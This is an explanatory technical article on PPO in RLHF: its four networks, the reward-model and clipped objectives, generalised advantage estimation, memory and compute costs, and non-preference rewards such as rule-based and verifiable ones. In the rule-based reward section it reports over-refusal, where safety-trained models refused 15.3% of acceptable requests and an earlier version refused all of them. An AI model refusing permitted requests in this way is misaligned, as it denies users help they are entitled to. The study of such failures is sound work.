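# Why PPO persists in RLHF, and the methods that aim to replace its four-model setup

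## How PPO trains a language model on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Before RLHF, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in text from the internet, which does not necessarily make it a good assistant. RLHF usually has three stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on example answers that people wrote. They then ask people to compare several answers to the same prompt, and train a separate network, the reward model, to predict those people's preferences. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

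The early large RLHF systems used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for that last stage. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO at OpenAI in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* for simulated robots and Atari games, and the parts specific to language came later. Training a language model with PPO normally requires four networks. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) write in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* that PPO is hard to train and scale up partly because all four must be coordinated.

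| Network | What it computes | Does PPO training change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The language model in training: a probability for every possible next token | Yes |
| Reference model | The same probabilities, from a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning | No |
| Reward model | One score for a complete response | No |
| Critic, or value model | At each token, a forecast of the reward the response will finally get | Yes |

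Many newer methods do without one or more of these networks. What they give up depends on what each network does in the original.

### From comparisons to a reward

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people struggled to give text consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful. RLHF therefore uses preference pairs, which consist of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had labellers rank four to nine responses at a time, so a single ranking could yield up to 36 pairs.

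The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns such pairs into scores. It assumes that every response has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an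 88% chance.

Training the reward model means choosing its weights $\phi$ so that the choices people actually made come out as likely as possible. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $D$ is the set of comparisons and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. A pair that the model scores correctly by a margin of 1 costs 0.31. The same margin the wrong way round costs 1.31, and gradient descent then pushes the two scores towards the right order. Adding a constant to every score leaves the loss as it was, so Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by hand, shifting the scores until the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

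The reward model is a language model whose final layer is replaced with one that outputs a single number. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), an open reproduction of earlier OpenAI work, uses only the number at the end-of-sequence token that closes a response. The model also outputs numbers at earlier tokens, which in one example ran from about −7 to 0.24 before a final score of 0.65, but the training loss doesn't include them and they can't serve as scores for partial responses. PPO therefore receives one score per response, whatever its length, and much of the algorithm exists to spread that score over the tokens.

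Reward models also predict human preferences only roughly. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues split the labellers into groups, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of held-out labellers with 69.6%.

### What the training maximises

The last stage does not simply chase the reward model's score. Its objective is the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference model:

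$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\, u_\theta(x,y) \,\right], \qquad u_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the policy's weights, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to response $y$, and $D$ is now a set of prompts. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. It is zero when their probabilities match and grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

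Since the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, the penalty splits into one term per token. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the policy has raised it to 0.4, the log-ratio is $\log 2$, or 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty for that token lowers the reward by 0.07.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) gives two purposes for the KL penalty. It encourages the policy to explore rather than collapse onto a single way of answering, and it keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

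This objective is defined independently of PPO. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, describes PPO as a practical procedure for approximately reaching the target that the objective defines.

### Policy gradients, baselines and advantages

The usual way to train a neural network is to differentiate the objective with respect to the weights. That runs into trouble here, because the policy picks discrete tokens at random, and ordinary differentiation cannot pass back through a random pick. Policy-gradient methods get round this with an identity from calculus: for any probability $p$ that depends on the weights, $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$. Applied to the expected reward, it gives

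$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

In reinforcement-learning terms, the token at position $t$ is the action $a_t$, and everything before it, including the prompt, is the state $s_t$. $R(x,y)$ is the total reward after subtracting the KL penalty. The gradient of a token's log-probability gives the direction to change the weights to make that token more likely, and the reward determines the size of the change. The formula uses the reward only as a number, so it doesn't need the reward's derivative.

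This estimate is correct on average but very noisy. For example, a policy might choose between two responses with equal probability, with a single weight setting the odds, and receive a reward of 11 for the better response and 10 for the worse one. The gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for the better response and −0.5 for the worse one. Sampling the better response therefore gives an estimate of 11 × 0.5 = 5.5, and sampling the worse one gives 10 × (−0.5) = −5. The average is 0.25, which slightly favors the better response, but the estimate from any single sample is at least twenty times as large, and half of the samples move the weight in the wrong direction.

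Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from each reward before multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the better response and −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25 for the worse one. The average is unchanged, and in this simple example the noise disappears entirely.

The trick is safe for any baseline $b(s_t)$ that does not depend on the token chosen at position $t$. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, states the reason in one line:

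$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\big[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big] = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all possible tokens always add up to 1, so the baseline doesn't change the gradient estimate's mean, though it can change the variance.

A good baseline is the reward one should expect at that point in the text. The value $V(s_t)$ is the average reward still to come if the policy carries on from state $s_t$. The action-value $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is the same average given that the next token is $a_t$. Their difference is the advantage:

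$$A(s_t,a_t) = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$$

A positive advantage means that the token did better than the policy's usual choice at that point, so training should make it more likely. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) note in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that weighting the gradient by the advantage gives almost the lowest variance possible. Computing the advantage exactly would mean averaging over every way the response might continue, so PPO trains a critic to estimate $V$.

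### The clipped objective

Generating text is slow, so it pays to take several gradient steps on each batch of responses. After one step, however, the responses come from a policy that no longer exists. PPO corrects for this with a probability ratio:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The old policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy as it was when it generated the batch. It does not require a fifth network, because the training program only has to store the probabilities from sampling time. Unlike the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which stays fixed from the start of reinforcement learning, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is updated with every batch.

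Maximising $\rho_t$ times the advantage with no restraint can produce destructively large updates. The clipped objective removes the incentive for them:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat A_t,\;\; \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage, and the average is over the tokens in the batch. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer end. A common setting for $\varepsilon$ is 0.2.

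Suppose a token had probability 0.10 when it was sampled. If its advantage is positive, raising the probability improves the objective until it reaches 0.12, after which the token contributes no gradient. If its advantage is negative, the gradient disappears once the probability falls below 0.08. Because the formula takes a minimum, clipping only removes the gradient when the probability has moved too far in the direction the advantage favors. If updates for other tokens lower this token's probability to 0.07 even though its advantage is positive, the unclipped term applies and the gradient pushes the probability back up. Clipping is not a hard limit, because all tokens share the same weights and an update that improves the objective for one token can move another past its boundary.

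The original evidence for clipping comes from seven simulated robot tasks with three runs each, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result on each task gets 1. Clipping with $\varepsilon$ at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best variant with a KL penalty averaged 0.74. That penalty measured distance from the old policy, not from a fixed reference model as in RLHF. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, partly because of a very low score on one task. The experiment shows what clipping is for, but the policies were networks with only two layers of 64 units, so it doesn't establish how much a language model needs clipping. Zheng and colleagues tested their own version of PPO on language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and identified constraints on the policy as the key factor in making the algorithm work.

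Small details can distort the ratio. Dropout, a common technique, randomly disables parts of a network during training, so the same weights give different probabilities on each pass and the ratios no longer start at 1. Huang and colleagues switched it off for this reason.

### The critic and generalised advantage estimation

The critic $V_\psi$, with weights $\psi$, reads a response and outputs one number per token. Stiennon and colleagues gave it the same size as the policy and completely separate weights, since updates to a shared network could damage the pretrained policy early in training. They started it from the weights of the reward model. Its loss is a squared error:

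$$L^{\text{VF}}(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\big(V_\psi(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}}\big)^2\Big]$$

In the simplest version, the target $V_t^{\text{targ}}$ is the reward the response received from position $t$ onwards. If a response ends with a reward of 1 and the critic predicted 0.5 at the start, the squared error there is 0.25, and training raises the prediction for similar openings.

With a critic in hand there are two ways to judge a token. One is to wait for the final reward and compare it with the forecast made before the token. The other is to look only one step ahead and ask whether the critic's forecast rose or fell once the token was in place. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) mixes them. It starts from the one-step change, the temporal-difference error:

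$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

and adds up these changes from position $t$ to the final position $T$, giving later ones less weight:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

$r_t$ is the reward at position $t$, $l$ counts tokens ahead, and the value after the last token is zero. A discount $\gamma$ below 1 would shrink later rewards. Lambert explains that nearly all RLHF training sets $\gamma$ to 1 because the score applies to the whole response and there is no principled reason to give early tokens less credit. The remaining setting, $\lambda$, ranges from 0 to 1 and controls how much the estimate relies on the critic.

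In an example response of three tokens, the critic predicts a final reward of 0.5 before the first token, 0.6 before the second and 0.3 before the third. The actual final reward is 1, and there is no discounting or KL penalty.

| Token | Forecast before it | Advantage, $\lambda = 0$ | Advantage, $\lambda = 0.95$ | Advantage, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.45 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
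| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3 | 0.37 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 |

PPO would make the second token more likely with $\lambda$ at 1 and less likely with $\lambda$ at 0. With $\lambda$ at 1, the token's advantage is positive because the response ended better than the critic had predicted before the token was generated. With $\lambda$ at 0, its advantage is negative because the critic's prediction fell from 0.6 to 0.3 after the token, and most of the credit goes to the third token for the recovery.

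Which is better depends on how accurate the critic is. If its forecasts are accurate, the second token was a mistake, and $\lambda = 0$ identifies it from a single sample, whereas $\lambda = 1$ would need many samples before the bad endings outweighed the lucky ones. But if the true expectation before the third token was still 0.6, the second token did no harm, and its penalty at $\lambda = 0$ is entirely an error. With $\lambda = 1$, the critic's faulty 0.3 never enters the second token's advantage. Schulman and colleagues' 2015 paper describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance. Setting $\lambda = 1$ adds no bias however poor the critic is, but the estimates are noisy. Lower values reduce the noise but add bias whenever the critic is inaccurate. Lambert uses 0.95, the middle value in the table, in sample code. It gives a result close to that of $\lambda = 1$ here because the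 response is so short. Over hundreds of tokens, distant changes would contribute little.

Without a critic, and with a single baseline of 0.5 for the whole response, all three tokens would have received an advantage of 0.5.

### One training step, in order

1. Sample. The policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch. The program stores the probability of every token, and these stored values serve as $\pi_{\text{old}}$.
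2. Score. The reward model reads each prompt with its finished response and returns one number. A response that hits the length limit before its end-of-sequence token commonly gets a penalty in place of a score.
3. Compute reference probabilities. The reference model writes nothing. It reads the policy's responses and returns the probability that it would have given to each token. The program takes the log-ratio at each position, multiplies it by $\beta$ and subtracts the result from the reward there. The reward model's score then goes onto the last token.
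4. Compute values. The critic reads the same responses and gives its forecast at every position. Since the KL costs are already in the rewards, the critic learns to forecast the score net of those costs.
5. Compute advantages. This step is arithmetic, with no network involved: GAE combines the rewards from steps 2 and 3 with the forecasts from step 4.
6. Update the policy and the critic. The policy recomputes the probabilities of the stored tokens under its present weights, which gives the ratio $\rho_t$, and takes gradient steps on the clipped objective. The critic takes gradient steps on its squared error. After a few passes over the batch the program discards it and returns to step 1 with the new policy.

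Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch, with 512 responses per batch for summarisation, and used two million responses in a full run. During this loop, only the policy generates text, while the reward model and the reference model just process it, which affects how much memory and time each model needs.

In some experiments they also added an outer loop, collecting new comparisons of the policy's output as it changed and retraining the reward model on them. On one summarisation dataset, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on comparisons of the original model's text. The loop made no clear difference on simpler style tasks.

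### How PPO came to this job

Christiano and colleagues published a method for learning a reward from human comparisons in June 2017, a month before the PPO paper. People watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots or Atari play and chose the better one. The method trained a reward network on these choices and trained agents on the learned reward with two older policy-gradient algorithms, advantage actor-critic for Atari and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) for the robots. Their paper leaves the choice of algorithm open but favours policy-gradient methods because the learned reward kept changing during training.

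TRPO, PPO's direct predecessor, places a hard limit on the KL divergence between the old and new policies at each update, but it is relatively complicated to implement. Schulman and colleagues presented PPO as a way to get TRPO's reliability by changing a few lines of an ordinary policy-gradient program.

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used PPO to fine-tune a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They used a learned reward and a KL penalty against the original model, an idea from earlier work on dialogue and music. When the task was to continue a text in a given style, people preferred the output of a model trained on 5,000 comparisons to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarisation went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the article, perhaps because some labellers judged accuracy quickly by checking whether the text was copied.

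Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarisation a year later, using larger models and supervising the labellers much more closely. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size that had only supervised training. Length accounts for some of the gain, as the preference for their models fell by about five points when the researchers controlled for it.

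Ouyang and colleagues then applied almost the same method to GPT-3, using prompts from OpenAI's customers. Labellers preferred the largest of the resulting InstructGPT models to GPT-3 85% of the time. Training with PPO alone made the models worse on several public benchmarks, but the researchers recovered most of the lost performance by mixing next-token training into the PPO updates.

These headline results compare models trained with PPO to models that had no reinforcement learning, so they are good evidence for training on human preferences but only weak evidence that PPO was the right way to do it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the 2026 review, attributes PPO's early dominance to its ability to use a learned reward while controlling how far the policy drifts. However, Christiano and colleagues had already used learned rewards without PPO, and the penalty that ties the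 policy to the reference model is part of the objective, which another algorithm could maximise just as well. PPO itself contributed the limit on each update and the token-by-token advantages from the critic.

Familiarity was probably another reason for using PPO. Ziegler and colleagues used PPO code released by one of the algorithm's authors, and PPO's lead author, John Schulman, also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. Lambert writes that when ChatGPT appeared, it was widely known that OpenAI had used a variant of PPO, and that many early efforts elsewhere built on that. The method was hard to reproduce, however. In 2024, Huang and colleagues published the first open reproduction of how the summarisation results improve with model size, and they listed more than 20 implementation details that mattered.

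## What the four models cost to run

The four networks require memory to hold, computation to run, engineering to coordinate and repeated trial runs to tune. Removing a network can sharply reduce one of these requirements and barely change another.

### Memory

A network in training needs far more memory than a frozen one. A common accounting gives each trained parameter 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for Adam, the usual optimiser, which keeps a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages based on past gradients. A frozen parameter needs only the 2 bytes of its weight. If each of the four networks has 70 billion parameters, the totals are:

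| Network | Bytes per parameter | Memory | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 16 | 1,120 GB | 44.4% |
| Critic | 16 | 1,120 GB | 44.4% |
| Reference model | 2 | 140 GB | 5.6% |
| Reward model | 2 | 140 GB | 5.6% |
| Total | | 2,520 GB | |

The four models together take 2,520 GB of memory, which requires 32 GPUs (the processors that train these models) with 80 GB each. Dropping the critic saves 44% of the memory, and dropping the reference model saves under 6%. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on stored pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so it needs neither a critic nor a separate reward model. Its policy and reference model take 1,260 GB, half the memory of the four-model setup.

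Each model's share of the memory hardly depends on the exact accounting. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses 4 bytes for each gradient instead of 2, which would raise the total here to 2,800 GB and the critic's share to 45%. Counting only the weights is more misleading, because it makes the reference model appear to need as much memory as the critic. In *Lecture 4* of his course on RLHF, Lambert lists four 7-billion-parameter models at about 14 GB each, or 56 GB in all, but he notes that this leaves out optimiser states, gradients and activations.

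Activations are the intermediate results that a network stores during a forward pass so that it can compute gradients afterwards. They can take as much memory as the models. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) estimates that ordinary PPO on Llama 7B, an open model from Meta, needs 220 GB per GPU with a batch of one response per GPU, including 112 GB for the models and 101 GB for activations. The researchers scaled this figure up from a smaller model because the 7B run overflowed their 80 GB GPUs. The figure isn't directly comparable with the table above, because their eight GPUs divided only the optimiser's state between them and each held full copies of the weights.

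### Computation

*ReaL* (2024) counts six calls to the four networks in one PPO step: one to generate responses, three to read them and two to train. As a rule of thumb, the backward pass that computes gradients takes twice the arithmetic of a forward pass. If a forward pass over the batch counts as 1 unit, generation takes 1, reading the responses takes 3, and one round of training takes 3 for each of the two trained networks. Of these 10 units, the critic accounts for 4 and the reference model for 1.

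Generation is therefore a tenth of the arithmetic, but it often takes more than half the time because the policy produces tokens one at a time. For each token, the GPUs read all the policy's weights from memory, 140 GB in the example above. A 512-token response takes 512 sequential reads, while a network that scores the finished response processes all 512 positions in one pass. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) states formally that the number of sequential steps grows in proportion to response length in generation, but not in scoring. During generation the GPUs spend much of their time waiting for memory, and *OPPO* (2025) reports GPU utilisation under 40%.

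In the *DeepSpeed-Chat* benchmark (Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023), generation was about 20% of the computation but could take a large part of the running time. Its share of the computation was larger than in the count above because the reward model and critic were tiny.

*RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a time share for PPO with all four models. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for reasoning training, where the setup can differ but the policy still has to generate responses.

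| Source | Setting | Share of step time spent generating |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | PPO with four models | Over 68% |
| Sheng and colleagues | PPO in NeMo-Aligner, which lacked a standard cache for generation | Up to 81% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Reasoning training, shorter responses | 49% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Reasoning training, longer chains of thought | 58% |

Estimates from earlier studies that Gholipour and colleagues cite range from about 70% to over 90%, with the highest values for long outputs. Uneven response lengths add to the problem because most of the GPUs can sit nearly idle while the last few responses finish. In a set of a million chatbot conversations, Wang and colleagues found a median response of 378 tokens, while one response in twenty was longer than 1,373. In one example, a group of GPUs was generating 24 responses at 1,453 tokens per second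 while another group, with a single response left, was generating 103 tokens per second. Moving five responses from the first group to the second raised their combined speed by 40%.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives rough times for each part of a step with a 70-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs: 30–45 seconds for generation, 5–8 for the reward model, 4–6 for the reference model, 8–12 for the PPO update and up to 3 for copying the new weights. It doesn't list the critic's forecasts separately. The midpoints of these ranges add up to about 60 seconds per step.

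These figures suggest why offline preference losses need less compute than PPO. A DPO step needs no generation, reward scoring or copying of weights to a generation engine, which saves about 45 seconds, 37 of them from generation. This estimate is based on PPO timings, and DPO's update differs from PPO's and handles two responses per prompt. DPO's stored responses also have to be produced, but only once, whereas PPO needs new ones after every batch because the policy has changed.

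Removing the critic saves more memory than time, because critic-free methods still have to generate responses. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026), replacing a full-size critic with small ones cut peak memory by 20% but shortened a step of roughly 800 seconds by only about 20 seconds.

Early open systems were already fairly cheap to run. Yao and colleagues put the PPO stage at 9 hours and $290 for a 13-billion-parameter policy on eight GPUs, and at 20 hours and $5,120 for a 175-billion-parameter policy on 64 GPUs. Those runs made one pass over about 132,000 prompts, with answers of only 256 tokens. On eight GPUs with half as much memory each, the 13-billion-parameter model needed 13.6 hours for all three stages of RLHF, and PPO took 10.8 of them.

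### Engineering

Training and generation work best with the policy's weights divided differently across GPUs. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on eight GPUs might be split into eight parts to make room for gradients and optimiser states. For generation, Sheng and colleagues describe a faster arrangement that splits the model into two parts and runs four copies side by side. On 16 GPUs, splitting a model of the same size into two parts instead of eight cut generation time by 60%.

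The program therefore has to rearrange the weights at every step. For a 70-billion-parameter policy that means moving 140 GB, which can take up to 36% of the step when training and generation run on different GPUs. It must also decide where the other three networks go. Sheng and colleagues compared their own system, released as verl, with the 2024 versions of three others:

| System | Where the networks sit | How the policy moves from training to generation |
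|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed-Chat | All share the same GPUs and take turns | The system re-splits a single copy |
| OpenRLHF | Each has its own GPUs | The system sends new weights to a second copy |
| NeMo-Aligner | Policy and reference model on one group, critic and reward model on another | Both stages use the same split |
| HybridFlow (verl) | A search picks the fastest arrangement | The system re-splits a single copy, and each GPU reuses the part it already holds |

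Separate GPUs let networks run at the same time, but they sit idle when their network isn't in use. In the OpenRLHF arrangement, every network except the policy waits during generation. The fastest arrangement depends on scale. With equal-sized networks on 16 to 64 GPUs, putting all four on the same GPUs was fastest. With 13-billion-parameter networks on 128 GPUs, separating them was fastest, with 64 GPUs for the policy, 32 for the critic and 16 each for the reward and reference models.

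Yao and colleagues measured DeepSpeed-Chat at 6 to 19 times the speed of Colossal-AI, an earlier system, on multiple GPUs. A year later, HybridFlow averaged 3.7 times the throughput of DeepSpeed-Chat and 3.3 times that of OpenRLHF. In both cases the developers were testing their own system, and the HybridFlow tests forced every response to the same length, so no time was lost waiting for longer responses to finish. Even so, software has increased speed more than dropping a network could. In the count above, removing the critic cuts 4 of the 10 units of arithmetic, which could make a step at most 1.7 times as fast.

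Newer systems also let generation continue while the policy trains. Waiting for long responses leaves hardware idle, but not waiting means training on responses from an out-of-date policy (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*). In *OPPO*, training on responses five steps old slowed learning and lowered the final model's quality.

### Tuning

A PPO run can finish without an error message even though the policy has learned the wrong thing. Much of what Huang and colleagues listed is not in the equations, and Lambert considers silent mistakes harder to find than mathematical errors. A program might put the reward in the last slot of a padded array instead of on the last token the policy wrote. It might also use stored probabilities where it should use current ones, so that the ratio stays near 1 and clipping never takes effect.

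The critic also needs careful initialization, because its early predictions shape the policy's first updates. Initializing it from the reward model puts its predictions close to the actual rewards. Initializing it from the fine-tuned language model with a random output layer takes fewer resources but makes early training unstable. Many teams train the critic alone for a while before updating the policy.

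Lambert also gives typical ranges for PPO's main settings, and most of them survive without a critic:

| Setting | Typical range | Needed without a critic? |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping range $\varepsilon$ | 0.1–0.2 | Yes |
| KL coefficient $\beta$ | 0.01–0.1 | Yes, if the penalty stays |
| Passes over each batch | 2–6 | Yes |
| Learning rate | 0.000001–0.000005 | Yes |
| Prompts per batch | 256–1,024 | Yes |
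| GAE's $\lambda$ | 0.95 | No |
| Weight of the critic's loss | 0.5–1.0 | No |

Poor settings may only show up well into a run, so tuning multiplies the other costs. Trying every combination of three values for each of two settings takes nine runs. Yao and colleagues put the cost of one run at $1,620 for a 66-billion-parameter policy on eight GPUs, so nine would cost about $14,600. Lambert recommends larger batches as a more effective way to stabilise training than most changes to settings, although they require generating more responses.

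### Cutting the bill while keeping PPO

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of the 16 bytes per trained parameter. It freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product the model adds to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix has 67 million entries. If $B$ has 128 columns and $A$ has 128 rows, together they have 2.1 million entries, about 3% as many. Only the entries in $A$ and $B$ need gradients and optimiser states.

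Since $W$ never changes, switching the adapters off turns the policy back into the reference model. Santacroce and colleagues used this to avoid storing the reference model separately. They did the same with the critic, which starts as a copy of the reward model and becomes the reward model again without its adapters. Their Hydra-PPO also runs all four networks on one shared trunk, with one output layer for tokens and another for rewards. The policy and critic each have their own adapters.

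In the 70-billion-parameter example, if adapters add 3% to the parameter count, each set takes 34 GB:

| Arrangement | Full-size trunks | Memory before activations |
|---|---|---|
| Training all weights | 4 | 2,520 GB |
| Adapters on the policy and critic | 4 | 627 GB |
| Adapters switched off to recover the frozen networks | 2 | 347 GB |
| One shared trunk | 1 | 207 GB |

In the last two rows, the reference model takes no extra memory, though it still needs its own forward pass. The critic's adapters on the shared trunk add 34 GB, compared with 1,120 GB for a full critic. Memory is therefore a much weaker reason to remove the reference model or the critic when developers use adapters.

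The measured savings are smaller, partly because activations remain. Santacroce and colleagues found that recovering the frozen networks from the trained ones cut memory use by about 20% without losing performance. On Llama 7B, PPO with adapters but four separate trunks used 68 GB per GPU with one response per batch. Sharing the trunk made room for four responses per batch in 71 GB and cut the time per response from 18.8 to 6.5 seconds.

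Sharing a trunk had mixed effects on quality. With GPT-4 as judge, the 7-billion-parameter Hydra-PPO model had an average win rate of 55.5% against the other methods tested, compared with 50.7% for PPO with separate trunks. At 1.3 billion parameters, separate trunks did better, with 56.6% to Hydra-PPO's 52.3%. Giving the policy and critic a single set of adapters made training unstable, and the resulting 7-billion-parameter model did worse on average than one with no reinforcement learning. The researchers didn't run PPO on all the weights because of its cost, so their results don't show how much quality is lost by training only adapters.

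Developers can also store weights less precisely. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) combined adapters with 8-bit weights because its training library required every GPU to hold every network. Each PPO run then took about 16 hours on two GPUs. Offloading moves data that the GPUs don't currently need into the computer's ordinary memory, but moving it back takes time. During training, HybridFlow offloads the copy of the policy's weights that it uses for generation.

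Shrinking the critic and reward model can save as much memory as removing the critic. With a policy and reference model of 70 billion parameters each, reducing the critic and reward model from 70 billion to 7 billion each lowers the total from 2,520 to 1,386 GB. Removing the critic but keeping a 70-billion-parameter reward model leaves 1,400 GB. Yao and colleagues used a reward model of only 350 million parameters with policies of up to 66 billion, but they were testing speed, so their runs provide little evidence about the effect on quality. Sheng and colleagues expected larger critics and reward models to give better results, and also tested a 13-billion-parameter policy with a critic and reward model of 70 billion each.

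## The argument that PPO accepts any reward

A common case for paying PPO's extra costs is that it can train on almost any score. In full, the argument runs:

1. Many useful training signals are scores that nobody can differentiate and that don't come as pairs of preferred and rejected responses.
2. PPO needs only a number for each response.
3. Preference losses, such as DPO's, need pairs.
4. So PPO applies where preference losses do not.

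Such scores are common, and PPO does work with them. However, so do many other methods, and developers can turn scores into pairs.

### Rewards that do not start as pairs

Even when the scores come from learned reward models, developers may combine them in ways that no single set of comparisons captures. For the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals sometimes conflict. A response received its safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score fell below 0.15. Otherwise it received its helpfulness score. The reward can therefore jump as the safety score crosses 0.15.

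Rewards can also come from written rules. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a classifier, a prompted copy of GPT-4, that checked responses against a rubric and supplied an extra reward during PPO. It could reward the policy for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing safe ones. Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI developed the idea in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). They split a safety policy into yes-or-no statements, such as whether a response contains a short apology or judges the user. A grader model estimated the probability that each statement was true, and they added a weighted sum of these estimates to the usual reward-model score.

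In human evaluation, the model trained this way gave safe responses 97.3% of the time and refused 3.0% of acceptable requests. A model trained on human safety comparisons gave safe responses every time but refused 15.3% of acceptable requests. An earlier version of that model had refused every acceptable request in the test set, because the comparisons contained too few low-ranked refusals. Feeding the rules directly into the reward avoided that problem. Both models used PPO, so the result favours the rule-based reward but doesn't show whether PPO is better than other algorithms.

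Some tasks need no learned judge at all. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, lists unit tests for code, exact-match answers in mathematics and format checks. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for training on such checks. It kept the usual RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaced the reward model with a program that returned 10 for a correct response and 0 for any other. About 30,000 prompts came from two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, and from instructions with checkable constraints, of the kind that the IFEval benchmark tests. Training started from models that had already been through DPO:

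| Benchmark | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 | 43.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| IFEval | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
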